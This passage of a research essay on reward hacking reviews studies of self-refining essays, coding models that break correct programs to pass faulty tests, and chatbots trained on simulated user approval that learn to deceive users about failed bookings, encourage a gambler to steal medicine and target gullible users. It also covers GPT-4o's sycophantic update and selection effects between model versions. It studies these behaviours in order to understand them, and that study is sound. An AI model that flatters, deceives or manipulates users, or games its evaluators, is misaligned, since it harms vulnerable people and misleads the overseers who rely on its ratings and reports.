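Those mistakes can build up because earlier drafts stay in the context. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute* (2025) discusses this as a limitation of its own method, which keeps high-scoring answers in the context to guide later attempts. If the scorer overrates a certain kind of answer, more of those answers stay in the context, and the model produces more like them. This can happen even if the model doesn't represent the scorer's weakness or plan to exploit it.

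### The essay experiment

Pan, He and colleagues compared a model's scores for its own revisions with human graders' scores in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (July 2024). They describe two other studies from about the same time. Alexander Pan's team found that tweets became more toxic as a model revised them to attract more engagement, but the audience was simulated. Wenda Xu's team found that models gave their own work increasingly inflated scores, but the team mostly measured the work's true quality by automatically comparing it with reference answers.

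The new experiment began with 23 personal essays that students had written for college applications. In each round, one copy of a model acted as judge, scoring the essay from 1 to 10 and suggesting improvements. Another copy acted as author and rewrote the essay. Both had the same rubric, which covered grammar, depth, detail and style. After five rounds, each essay had six versions, including the original. The researchers used two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and let the author and the judge each see either one or three earlier rounds. The four combinations gave 92 series of essays per model.

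The team also hired 23 people with humanities backgrounds to grade the essays by the same rubric. Three people graded each version, and nobody saw more than one version from the same series. An "offline" judge then scored the essays one at a time. It was the same model as the judge inside the loop, but it had no access to the history and its scores did not affect the revisions.

With GPT-3.5, the judge inside the loop and the human graders gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then climbed well above the human ones and levelled off, while the human scores stalled and fell in the last round. The offline judge's scores stayed close to the human scores throughout.

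One series began with a student's essay about leading a school choral-speaking team. The first rewrite mostly reworded the essay, changing "I felt a shadow enveloping me" to "an overwhelming sense of disappointment lingered within me", yet the judge's score for detail rose from 5 to 8. The second added two sentences explaining the moral after the student's closing joke, and the score for depth rose from 7 to 9. The third left the essay unchanged, but the score for detail fell from 9 to 7. The judge's scores were therefore noisy as well as inflated, so the averages are more informative than any one series.

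The judge's scores rose steadily, but the human graders' scores did so only for grammar and punctuation. On the other parts of the rubric, the human scores stopped improving after one round or fell in the last few.

### Judges inside and outside the loop

The two GPT-3.5 judges were the same model reading the same essays, so the difference in their scores must have come from the history. In the earlier notation, the output x stayed fixed while the rater's state θ, here the judge's context, changed. Suppose the humans and the offline judge both give a final draft a 6, and the judge inside the loop gives it an 8, so that the whole two-point gap comes from the change in θ. If the author had found a trick that fooled GPT-3.5 in general, the offline judge would have given the draft a high score too.

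Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and the judge share weaknesses because they are the same model, and so move towards essays that both misjudge. This can't be the whole explanation, because the offline judge had the same weights and didn't misjudge those essays to the same extent. Any shared weakness must have depended on the session history to take effect.

Results from the four settings support this. When the author and the judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, the judge's scores diverged from the human scores, and more so with three rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers of rounds, the gap was not statistically significant, even though one of them saw more rounds than in the one-round setting. The amount of history alone therefore doesn't explain the inflation. But each setting had only 23 series, so the tests could have missed a real gap.

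GPT-4's scores also exceeded the human scores in the middle rounds, but the human scores rose later and the gap was smaller. Pan and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be less susceptible, although two models are too few to establish a trend.

### How newer models respond to earlier scores and comments

Nobody appears to have repeated the essay experiment with a current model, but later studies have tested parts of the loop. *RefineBench* (2025) asked 34 models to improve their own answers without guidance and checked the results against a list of requirements. Over five rounds, the score changes for leading proprietary reasoning models ranged from −0.8% to +2.6%. If such a model's ratings of its own answers rose steeply over the same rounds, most of the rise would probably be inflation.

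Seeing a low earlier score can also lower an AI judge's ratings. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, asked eight models to rate 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt also described the text as a revision and gave it a prior score, chosen at random from below the pass mark. Seven of the models rated the same texts lower in this condition. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, and Claude's pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor a warning to ignore the extra information reduced the effect in the case the team tested.

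The judge in the essay experiment had also seen lower scores for earlier drafts, yet its ratings went up. This may be because it had seen its own advice and the author's response to it, whereas Kapetanovic and colleagues' judges saw only a few lines about an earlier attempt. The two studies also used different models and tasks. Together they show that history can raise or lower a judge's ratings, so a developer can't correct for its effect by subtracting a fixed amount.

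Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, tested how repeated rewriting affects ratings when the judges have no history. They had models rewrite 120 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference to sound more impressive while keeping the science the same. Five AI reviewers then rated the papers on a ten-point scale. A single rewrite by Claude Opus 4.8 raised the average rating by 0.38 points, while one by GPT-5.5 raised it by 0.03. Further rewrites brought diminishing gains.

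The team also gave the rewriting model a review of its first rewrite before it made a second. These second rewrites scored 0.04 points lower on average than those made without a review. The review didn't help even when GPT-5.5 wrote it, revised the paper and rated the result. Better presentation could therefore earn undeserved points from a fresh judge, which is ordinary proxy gaming, but a round of comments did not make the gaming more effective. Because the reviewers never saw the earlier drafts, the study doesn't show whether a current model's ratings would rise if it reviewed successive drafts in the same session.

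### Revising code against faulty tests

Tests of a computer program are also evaluators, but unlike the judge in the essay experiment, they don't change during the session. In *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), researchers took 184 programming problems and made two tests in each one wrong by swapping their expected answers. After every attempt, the model saw one test that its program had failed and could revise the program, up to eight times. Separate hidden tests, all correct, measured whether the program worked.

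| Revisions so far | Correct programs, GPT-5 | Correct programs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.4% | 68.9% |
| 1 | 71.4% | 60.5% |
| 2 | 79.7% | 59.7% |
| 3 | 73.4% | 55.3% |
| 4 | 79.5% | 55.5% |
| 7 | 75.0% | 50.0% |
| 8 | 78.1% | 51.2% |

GPT-5 tended to satisfy whichever test it had seen last. It often broke a correct program to pass a wrong test, then repaired it when a correct test failed. Claude's errors accumulated instead, but its programs improved with revision when all the tests were correct.

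In one problem, a shopper can steal items from his trolley while the cashier scans others. If scanning takes no time, he must pay for everything, which came to 111 in one test. The faulty version of that test gave the answer as 0. The model's original program handled this case correctly, but the revised one let the shopper skip the checkout altogether. Chen and colleagues call this semantic drift, because the program now solves a different problem. Semantic drift accounted for 40 to 70% of such errors in most of the models. Adding a special rule for the exact test case was rarer in most of them and would be easier for a person to spot.

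The experiment was harsher than most real projects. Each problem had only four visible tests, two of which were wrong. A correct program failed only the faulty tests, so the model had to ignore every failure it saw to keep its program correct. Following a failed test is usually sensible, so the results show how much damage bad feedback can do, but not how often it occurs in practice.

Training can make models more or less likely to follow bad feedback. After reinforcement learning on ordinary coding problems, the small model Qwen3 8B produced 855 revisions that wrongly satisfied a faulty test, up from 229. Part of that rise may reflect greater skill, since the count included only programs that also passed the correct visible tests. When the researchers added faulty tests to the training data, the number dropped to 85. Revision then raised the model's share of correct programs from 47.7% to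 50.5%, whereas revision had lowered it from 47.0% to 41.4% without faulty tests in the training data. Adding the faulty tests also slightly worsened performance on a separate set of problems with correct tests.

Both experiments are called in-context reward hacking, but different parts of the loop failed. From the first round, the faulty tests would have misled any model that trusted them. The essay judge's scores started close to human scores and became less accurate over the session, so that experiment is the closer parallel to rater drift.

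### When the evaluator is a person

A user who asks a chatbot for six rewrites of a cover letter is in much the same position as the judge inside the loop. She has read every draft, asked for changes and seen the chatbot make them. If she then gives a thumbs-up, her rating may also help train the next model.

Pan and colleagues deliberately let each human grader see only one version, so the ratings can't show how someone who had commented on earlier drafts would rate the final one. Nobody appears to have compared ratings of the final draft from people who commented on every AI draft with ratings from people who saw only the last.

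Research on revision in general gives some reason to expect inflated ratings. *The revision bias* (Garcia-Rada, John and colleagues, 2019) reports nine studies of how people judge things that have changed. According to the abstract in National Affairs' *department of duh*, people thought revised things were better even when they hadn't objectively improved. MBA students also rated their revised résumés more highly the more they differed from the originals.

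*Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) found that seeing an earlier version of a paper had no detectable lasting effect on reviewers' scores. In the experiment, 108 researchers reviewed an invented paper. Some first saw a frozen graph that made the results look weak. The experimenters then blamed a technical error, showed them the working animation and let them change their scores. Their revised scores were indistinguishable from those of reviewers who had seen the working version from the start. However, the frozen graph had lowered the initial overall scores only modestly, so the study could have missed a small effect. The reviewers also hadn't asked for the change, and they saw it as a technical fix rather than the author's response to their advice.

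Two studies of people writing with AI come closer to the cover-letter case. *CoWriter* (2026) compared documents written with two AI tools and reports that the writers and independent raters broadly agreed on which tool produced better ones. This agreement doesn't rule out inflated ratings, because a writer who overrated all her documents by one point would still rank them correctly.

In Naveed and Fain's writing study, the AI gave the feedback and people revised their own drafts over about three exchanges. Quality rose by an average of 0.30 points on a five-point scale, and the final drafts were no better or worse when the feedback was flattering. Repeated feedback therefore doesn't have to damage the work, at least over a few rounds. The result doesn't show whether the writers came to overrate their drafts.

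A person might resist the inflation better than GPT-3.5 did, because she doesn't share the author's weights and may notice faults that it misses. But any effect on her could last longer, because she can carry her memory of the drafts, and any taste she acquired from them, into her next conversation, while a judge model loses its history when a developer clears its context.

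## Training on users' approval

When a developer trains a model on a user's thumbs-up, that rating affects how the model answers other people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what a model learns when some users approve of harmful answers. They simulated the users because repeatedly training on real people's ratings would have been expensive and, for topics such as drug use, ethically questionable.

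### A training loop with simulated users

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that already had safety training. Each round had four steps:

1. The model talks to simulated users, starting from situations written by another language model. There were about 128,000 of these, so the model never saw the same one twice.
2. A language model playing the user rates each reply from 1 to 10.
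3. The researchers treat the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, and discard the rest.
4. Training makes replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second less likely. The updated model then begins the next round.

The researchers used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization for the last step, which learns from individual answers marked good or bad. This method suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, since users rarely compare two answers to the same question. The researchers trained the model until ratings levelled off, then tested the version with the highest ratings, as a developer probably would.

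| Setting | The simulated user | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants to give in to a harmful urge, such as gambling or violence, and likes replies that approve | To encourage the urge and leave out the risks |
| Booking | Dislikes errors, and cannot see that the booking tool has failed | To claim success, carry on as if nothing had happened, or talk the user out of booking |
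| Advice on actions | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, and enjoys it if they do | To play down the risks, so that more users try it |
| Politics | Prefers answers that fit their ideology | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of taking medicine from work to sell. The trained model called her plan clever and told her to watch the inventory so that nobody would notice.

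Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. This surprised the researchers, because the starting model seldom gave harmful replies and training can find new behaviour only through random variation in the model's output. But small variations are enough, because if a slightly more indulgent reply gets a slightly higher rating, the next round starts from a slightly more indulgent model.

The model learned to please users in the therapy and politics settings and to fool them in the booking setting. The advice setting comes closest to changing the rater.

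### Ratings that depend on what the user did next

In the advice setting, a user might ask whether online bingo is a safe way to relax. After the model replies, the simulation uses a separate prompt to estimate how likely the user now is to play, then randomly decides whether they do based on that estimate. The user tells the model what they decided and how it felt, and those who played report a good experience. The model replies again, and the simulated user, whom the researchers described as emotional, rates this reply too.

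Suppose a user who has played bingo rates the second reply in a conversation 9, and a user who hasn't played rates it 5. The average of the ratings for the first and second replies determines whether the conversation counts as good or bad, so the first reply gets credit for a good mood that it helped to create.

| First reply | Rating of first reply | Chance that the user plays | Expected rating of second reply | Average |
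|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns about gambling | 7 | 20% | 5.8 | 6.4 |
| Encourages the user | 6 | 70% | 7.8 | 6.9 |

The user in this example prefers the warning when she reads it, but training favours encouragement. The second reply could be identical in both rows. Its rating differs because the user's state, θ, differs, and the first reply influenced that state. Training that optimises each reply separately, as in Nie and colleagues' work, would not credit the first reply for its effect on the second reply's rating.

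The change in the simulated user lasts for only one conversation, and the next round uses new users with the same instructions, so the raters' standards cannot drift from round to round. Partly for this reason, Williams and colleagues call the behaviour "feedback gaming". They reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes, such as changes in a person's values. They also tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and harm did not increase significantly compared with conversations of one or two turns. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about models that plan far ahead.

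### Learning to target two users in a hundred

Many people who talk to a chatbot about a gambling problem want help stopping. The researchers therefore ran the therapy setting again with two groups of users. One group gave high ratings to replies that approved of behavior such as overspending, and the other gave high ratings to replies that advised against it. Notes about each user, similar to a chatbot's saved memory, described people in the first group as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and people in the second as independent.

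Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful replies, the model learned to encourage those users while giving the others appropriate advice. Their small number did not protect them. If most users rate a warning 8 and encouragement 2, while the exploitable 2% rate a warning 3 and encouragement 9, the model gets the highest average rating by warning most users and encouraging the 2%.

| What the model does | Average rating |
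|---|---|
| Warns everyone | 7.90 |
| Encourages everyone | 2.14 |
| Encourages only the exploitable users | 8.02 |

Targeting raises the average rating by only 0.12 points, so a developer watching the average would hardly notice the difference. It doesn't lower other users' ratings, so training on those ratings doesn't discourage it.

In a follow-up in which half the users were exploitable, the notes did not mention gullibility and differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for exploitable users and blue for the rest. The model learned to target the red group faster than it had learned to target users described as gullible. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" had made the safety-trained model more careful.

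In another version, the two groups opened with identical messages, so the model had to tell them apart from what they said next. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of those with other users. These mistakes would lower the model's average rating much more if exploitable users were rare. With the ratings in the table, a model that couldn't tell users apart would gain from encouragement only if more than half were exploitable. The 2% result therefore depends on a reliable cue for telling users apart.

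Saved memory could provide such cues in a real chatbot. OpenAI has seen cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, although it has no evidence that memory increases sycophancy in general.

Selection by ratings is enough to explain the targeting, whether or not the model represented changing the user as a goal. Some of the model's written reasoning makes the targeting look more intentional. When the researchers asked it to think in a scratchpad before replying to a man tempted to take methamphetamine, it wrote that validating his beliefs would keep him coming back. More often, it justified harmful advice as good for the user. But the researchers had written the scratchpad prompt to press the model to keep asking what motivated it, and they had not used written reasoning during training. The reasoning may also be a justification for an answer the model would have given anyway.

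### Why safety data and filters helped only in part

The researchers first tried mixing publicly available safety data into every round. These datasets contain examples of preferred and rejected replies, which should discourage harmful answers. Harm in the therapy setting fell only slightly, even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data.

A likely reason is that the two kinds of data taught the model how to behave in different situations. The safety examples encouraged caution in general, but few would have resembled a conversation with a user whose notes marked them as exploitable. The model could learn to be cautious elsewhere and still encourage that user.

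The same gap makes standard tests less reliable. Training on exploitable ratings often barely changed the model's scores for sycophancy and toxicity. When only 2% of users were exploitable, the trained model scored no differently from the starting model. Adding safety data improved the scores without removing the harmful behaviour, which could give a developer false confidence.

The second remedy used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to filter out conversations it judged harmful before they could count as good examples. The researchers tested versions of the filter that used a general instruction, a long list of principles or a stricter five-point scale. They also tried using the removed conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version worked best in every setting.

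In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from learning to falsely claim that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for instance by raising doubts about the destination. The judge missed much of this behaviour, even though it could see that the booking tool had failed and its instructions listed hiding an error as an example of deception. Training with a filter rewards replies that please the user and get past the judge, so if the judge detects false statements more easily than gentle discouragement, the model learns to discourage users from booking.

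Filtering failed differently in the therapy and politics settings, where the judge recognised most of the openly harmful replies and the remaining conversations were much milder. The model still went further in the direction that these borderline examples rewarded and learned to produce openly harmful replies.

### How much the simulation can show

The experimenters decided what their users would like. They told the rating model that some users wanted approval for overspending, and they made harmful actions turn out well and the booking tool fail every time. They also told the chatbot that users would not know about an error unless it mentioned one, so it did not have to discover this itself. The study shows that a chatbot can learn through training to find and exploit such ratings, but not how many real people give them. Williams and colleagues say they wanted to show that the behaviour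 can arise in plausible settings, not to estimate how common it is.

The main model was also small, with 8 billion parameters, but harmful behaviour increased in three models from Google's Gemma 2 family too, the largest with 27 billion. Commercial chatbots have more safety training and better judges, but they are also better at working out what a particular user wants.

Williams and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues' study as evidence from real people, but flaws in the study's training make it weaker support than it first appeared. They also note that some of the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do dangerous things happened on platforms known to train on user feedback or engagement. This fits their results, but companion apps may also attract more vulnerable people, and nobody has shown that the training caused those replies.

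### OpenAI's April 2025 update

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, offers evidence from a system with hundreds of millions of real users. The company combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including fresher data and better use of memory, and added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new reward signal. According to OpenAI, the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

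A made-up example shows how extra weight on thumbs could have this effect. Suppose a plain answer scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on predicted thumbs, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 8. If thumbs make up a fifth of the total reward, the plain answer wins by 7.4 to 6.4. If they make up half, the flattering answer wins by 7.0 to 6.5, even though the answers and the users' tastes are the same.

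In OpenAI's tests, the updated model generally scored well on fixed sets of questions, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, though their concerns were more about tone and style. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model despite the testers' unease because users had responded well.

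The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use, including user feedback, that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

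Users' approval misled OpenAI in both training and launching the model, although the evidence is stronger for the launch. The company says directly that it launched the model because users responded positively. Its explanation of the training is an "early assessment" of several changes made at once, and the company did not report a comparison with a version trained without the thumbs signal.

The episode does not show that users' standards had shifted, because people who had always enjoyed agreement would have produced the same ratings. OpenAI did not report any repeated ratings of the same answers, which could have distinguished the two explanations. The quick reversal is slight evidence against users having come to accept more flattery, since their feedback helped to reveal the problem within days.

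OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help if flattery pleases people at first and annoys them later. But if months of use change what satisfies someone, a long-term measure records the changed user's judgement. It could then reward influence like that in the earlier example of Alice, whose assistant made her content to abandon her diet.

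### How developers use approval now

Two teams at Meta have made different choices about users' ratings. Han and colleagues trained a chatbot directly on predicted hearts, but Nie and colleagues decided against training directly on such predictions. In a small study, predicted thumbs-ups and predictions of whether a user would continue the conversation agreed well with their main reward model. But they found several ways in which a chatbot could exploit these signals:

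- Users often give no rating to a clarifying question but reward the final answer, so the signal favours long answers over asking what the user means.
- Thumbs-ups, like hearts, cluster at the end of conversations, where thanks and flattery are common.
- Some kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play, attract a different share of positive ratings, so a reward model can learn to recognise the topic instead of judging the reply.
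- A rating may reflect how the user felt about earlier replies.

The team instead used these predictions to help rank candidate replies, then trained the next model on the best ones. Users' approval still influenced the model's weights, but comparisons by trained annotators remained the main signal.

Old outputs can also influence the next model without anyone approving of them. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so emojis could not affect the score. The chatbot's average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The researchers attribute the rise to the conversations used as prompts, because models tend to copy the style of earlier replies.

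OpenAI continued to learn from users after the GPT-4o episode. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that sends each question to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. OpenAI continuously trains the router on when users switch models, which responses they prefer, and measured correctness. Users' approval can therefore affect which model they get as well as how each model writes.

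OpenAI's larger change was to score GPT-5's replies for sycophancy and use the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of conversations, the sycophancy score (lower is better) fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. The A/B results are more convincing because they come from a random sample of real replies. They suggest that a developer can greatly reduce visible flattery by measuring and penalising it.

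A sycophancy score is still a proxy, however. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the system card, welcomes the improvement but warns that penalising obvious flattery could eventually teach models to flatter in ways people do not notice. The booking experiment gives some reason for concern, since its filter replaced lies with subtler nudges. OpenAI's figures do not show that GPT-5 shifted in the same way, but a test that detects only recognisable flattery could miss such a shift.

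Users' reactions also influence designers directly. A post on OpenAI's forum, *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, quotes a company notice saying that GPT-5 would become warmer, with small touches such as "Good question", because people had found it too formal. This time OpenAI had a test for sycophancy, the likely side effect, and reported no increase.

After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI promised that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch even when A/B results looked good. It has since expanded its tests from flattery to emotional reliance (unhealthy dependence on the chatbot). OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced a test set for this in October 2025, as part of work with more than 170 mental health experts. For GPT-5.5 Instant in 2026, OpenAI had simulated users hold long conversations with the model and checked every reply, not only the last one as in its standard tests.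 This can catch a chatbot that starts well but gradually gives in to the user.

These tests compare replies with written policies, so users who had grown fonder of flattery could not raise the scores by approving of it. The tests do not measure whether users have changed, and most do not estimate how often a problem occurs in ordinary use. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model did better than its predecessor on emotional reliance among users under 18, but the test deliberately uses difficult cases. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI also estimated failure rates on prompts resembling everyday traffic, but for disallowed content, not flattery.

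## Selection between model versions when no model aims to change its users

Even if a chatbot's training scores only the current reply and never rewards influence over users, developers can unintentionally reward that influence when they choose which version to keep. A version that has made its users more lenient by the time they rate it can beat a better version.

### Incentives that a learner ignores

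Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied this kind of selection with small simulated learners. Their first example is a recommender system scored on how well it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by making better predictions, or by changing its users so that their clicks become easier to predict. They call such a change auto-induced distributional shift, because the algorithm alters the mix of inputs it later receives. The recommender may change what individual users like, or which users stay. The shift can also be welcome, as when a collision alarm changes its own data by preventing crashes.

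A system may never learn to change its users even when doing so would raise its score. Krueger and colleagues therefore use four terms:

- The incentive is present if changing users would improve the score.
- It is hidden from a learner that would not learn to act on it, beyond chance, even with unlimited capacity and training.
- It is revealed to a learner that would learn to act on it.
- A learner pursues the incentive if it actually changes users in this way.

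A click predictor that ignores its effect on future users has a hidden incentive to change them. A new training method can reveal that incentive without any change to the score. Hiding the incentive gives the learner no reason to protect users' existing preferences, so the learner may still change them by accident. Krueger and colleagues often prefer hiding the incentive to building a system that tries to keep people as they are, since good arguments and evidence also change people.

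### How copying the best performers revealed the incentive

The training method studied was population-based training, which runs several learners side by side. In an inner loop, each learner improves in the usual way. After a set number of steps, called the interval, an outer loop compares the learners' scores and replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. It also makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. Engineers use the method to find good settings automatically.

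In the prediction test, a learner repeatedly guesses two random numbers. Both average zero, so zero is the best guess for each at any single step. But a guess above 0.5 for one of them removes all the random variation from the other at the next step. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, guessing zero for both gives an expected total squared error of 2 per step. Always guessing just over 0.5 for one number adds about 0.25 to the error but removes 1, for a total of about 1.25. A learner that reduces only its current error has no reason to guess above 0.5, because doing so raises the current error and lowers only the next one.

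The second test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous choice.

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the current reward but subtracts 1 from the next, so a learner that always cooperates averages 0, while one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set the learners to maximise only the current reward, so defecting was the behaviour they wanted. Cooperating here is like giving a slightly worse answer now in return for a more lenient user later.

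Ordinary learners without the outer loop almost never acted on the hidden incentive in either test. With population-based training, learners in large populations often gave up some current performance to improve their later situation. This was more likely in larger populations because they contained a greater number of unusual learners, and with shorter intervals between rounds of copying because they allowed more rounds.

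In the prisoner's dilemma, this happened even when the outer loop compared learners after every step using only their current scores, so it did not depend on judging them over a longer period. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so it starts from a better position. Suppose all five learners in a population cooperate and one switches to defecting. It earns 0.5 while the others earn 0, so the outer loop copies it over one of them. Two steps later, both defectors earn −0.5 because of their own earlier defections. The cooperators still earn 0, and within a few more steps the outer loop has replaced both defectors with copies of cooperators.

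Q-learning, an ordinary short-sighted method, can cooperate even without an outer loop. It mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs because its current choice usually matched its previous one. This happened only when the researchers set particular starting conditions, including an artificial record of a bad result from defecting.

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a user arrived, the recommender chose the top article and the user clicked on an article. Seeing an article at the top always increased the user's interest in that type. Types of user who liked what they saw also became more likely to return. Every ten steps, the outer loop copied the most accurate of 20 recommenders.

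Across 20 runs, population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, and users' interests changed faster and further than under ordinary training. The mix of users also changed faster, typically ending with a single type after a few hundred steps. This extra drift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate; below that, population-based training caused less drift than ordinary training.

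The researchers built the drift into the simulation, so the results show that selection can accelerate it but are not evidence that real readers respond this way. The pattern appeared only when the mix of users changed faster than the users' interests did. Accuracy and drift are also hard to separate, because a recommender becomes more accurate when its remaining users are all alike.

### Context swapping and its failure

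Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through several copies of the environment. A learner that gives up reward to improve one copy leaves before it benefits, and the next learner gets the reward instead. If there are more learners than steps between the outer loop's score comparisons, no learner returns to the same copy before the next comparison.

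In the two small tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen with ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten learners compared after every step, which still cooperated in up to 20% of choices. Context swapping also stopped Q-learning from cooperating most of the time in any run.

In the news recommender, context swapping, which rotates learners through copies of the environment, had no significant effect on how fast or how far users drifted under population-based training. Without population-based training, it mainly made learning harder. Krueger and colleagues think the method was unsuitable because the users in each copy changed in different ways, so the best recommendations for one copy no longer suited the next. A developer who moved chatbot users between versions might have the same problem if the versions had shaped their users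 differently.

### When selection can widen the proxy gap

For selection to favour versions that make raters more lenient, four things need to hold:

1. Versions differ in how they affect raters.
2. Later versions inherit the difference.
3. The effect lasts until the raters give their judgements.
4. Each version's score comes from raters it has affected.

The list adapts the usual requirements for natural selection, which are variation, heredity and differences in how successfully variants spread. None of them requires a model to represent its users or have goals for them. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, uses a "behavioral selection model" to predict which patterns of thought training will favour. In this model, a pattern gains influence through the consequences of the behaviour it causes. A version that made its users more lenient on purpose would therefore get the same advantage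 as one that did so by accident, if both behaved the same way.

Suppose a developer tests two versions of a chatbot for four weeks and compares the ratings at the end. Version A's answers deserve 6.0 out of 10 and Version B's deserve 5.8. Version B makes its users 0.1 points more lenient each week, perhaps by flattering them, while Version A has no such effect.

| Design of the test | Final rating of A | Final rating of B | Winner |
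|---|---|---|---|
| Each user stays with one version | 6.0 | 6.2 | B |
| The developer reshuffles users every week | 6.2 | 6.0 | A |

When the developer reshuffles users, both groups spend an average of two weeks with B, so both become 0.2 points more lenient. This removes B's advantage and the better version wins, but the average rise in leniency across all users is the same 0.2 points as without reshuffling.

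If the developer launches B, everyone eventually becomes 0.4 points more lenient. Suppose four more launches each lower quality by 0.2 and raise leniency by 0.4. After all five, the average rating has risen from 6.0 to 7.0, while quality has fallen from 6.0 to 5.0. Each winning version had a higher rating than its rival in a fair, randomised test.

This result requires each version's effect to stop growing after four weeks, reach all users before the next test and never fade. Every new challenger must also add an effect of its own, because an effect that both versions share raises both scores equally. Many real challengers would simply be better, and selection would favour those too. The example shows that the process is possible but does not show how common versions like B are.

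Whether B overtakes A depends on how quickly its users' leniency fades. If half of the accumulated leniency faded each week, it would never exceed 0.2 points, and B would never overtake A.

The example assumes that B's users become more generous to every answer. If they instead come to prefer flattery, and A does not flatter, they will not rate A any higher. Weekly reshuffling would then leave both versions at 6.0, removing B's lead without revealing that A was better.

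### Selection among language models

In recent experiments, selection changed language models' behaviour in ways that nobody rewarded directly. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave arithmetic problems to populations of 20 agents for 25 rounds. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. They earned money for answering. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a reworded copy of a successful agent's prompt.

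Agents paid fines for wrong answers in one market and a fee for each token (piece of text) they wrote in another. In a third condition, the researchers removed and copied agents at random.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Average tokens, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Random removal and copying | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

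Penalizing token use made accuracy collapse, although wrong answers brought no penalty and no extra reward. The model solves such problems better when it writes out its working, so prompts that saved tokens also produced more mistakes. One surviving prompt told the agent that "silence is mandatory". Rewording alone does not explain the collapse, because accuracy tended to rise, but not significantly, when prompts were copied at random.

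The agents never learned the market's rules or how well they had done, and they had no memory between rounds, so they could not have planned their response to the charges. In eight of the ten runs that charged for tokens, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder. The experiment demonstrates variation, inheritance and selection, but it had no human raters, and the market's rules stayed the same. It also used one model and a deliberately simple task.

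*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) studies selection by an imperfect test. Each simulated model held a set of beliefs, and each belief had a test score and a true value to the world. When scores and values were unrelated, a quarter of all possible beliefs scored well but did harm, and repeated selection raised their share to about 35%. When scores and values matched perfectly, there were no such beliefs. Stronger selection moved the population to its final state faster but barely changed that state.

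In more complex versions of the simulation, Eicher found significant reductions in harmful beliefs only when the evaluator improved and the tests changed over time. The simulated models never influenced their evaluator, so the harm came from ordinary proxy gaming. If models could also make the evaluator worse, the link between score and value would weaken as selection continued.

In real AI development, part of this selection happens outside training. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) distinguishes the training of a single model from the choices by developers, consumers and regulators that determine which models people use, copy or ban. It compares training to an organism's development, and those choices to the forces that decide whether the organism survives and reproduces.

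### Checkpoints, A/B tests and launches

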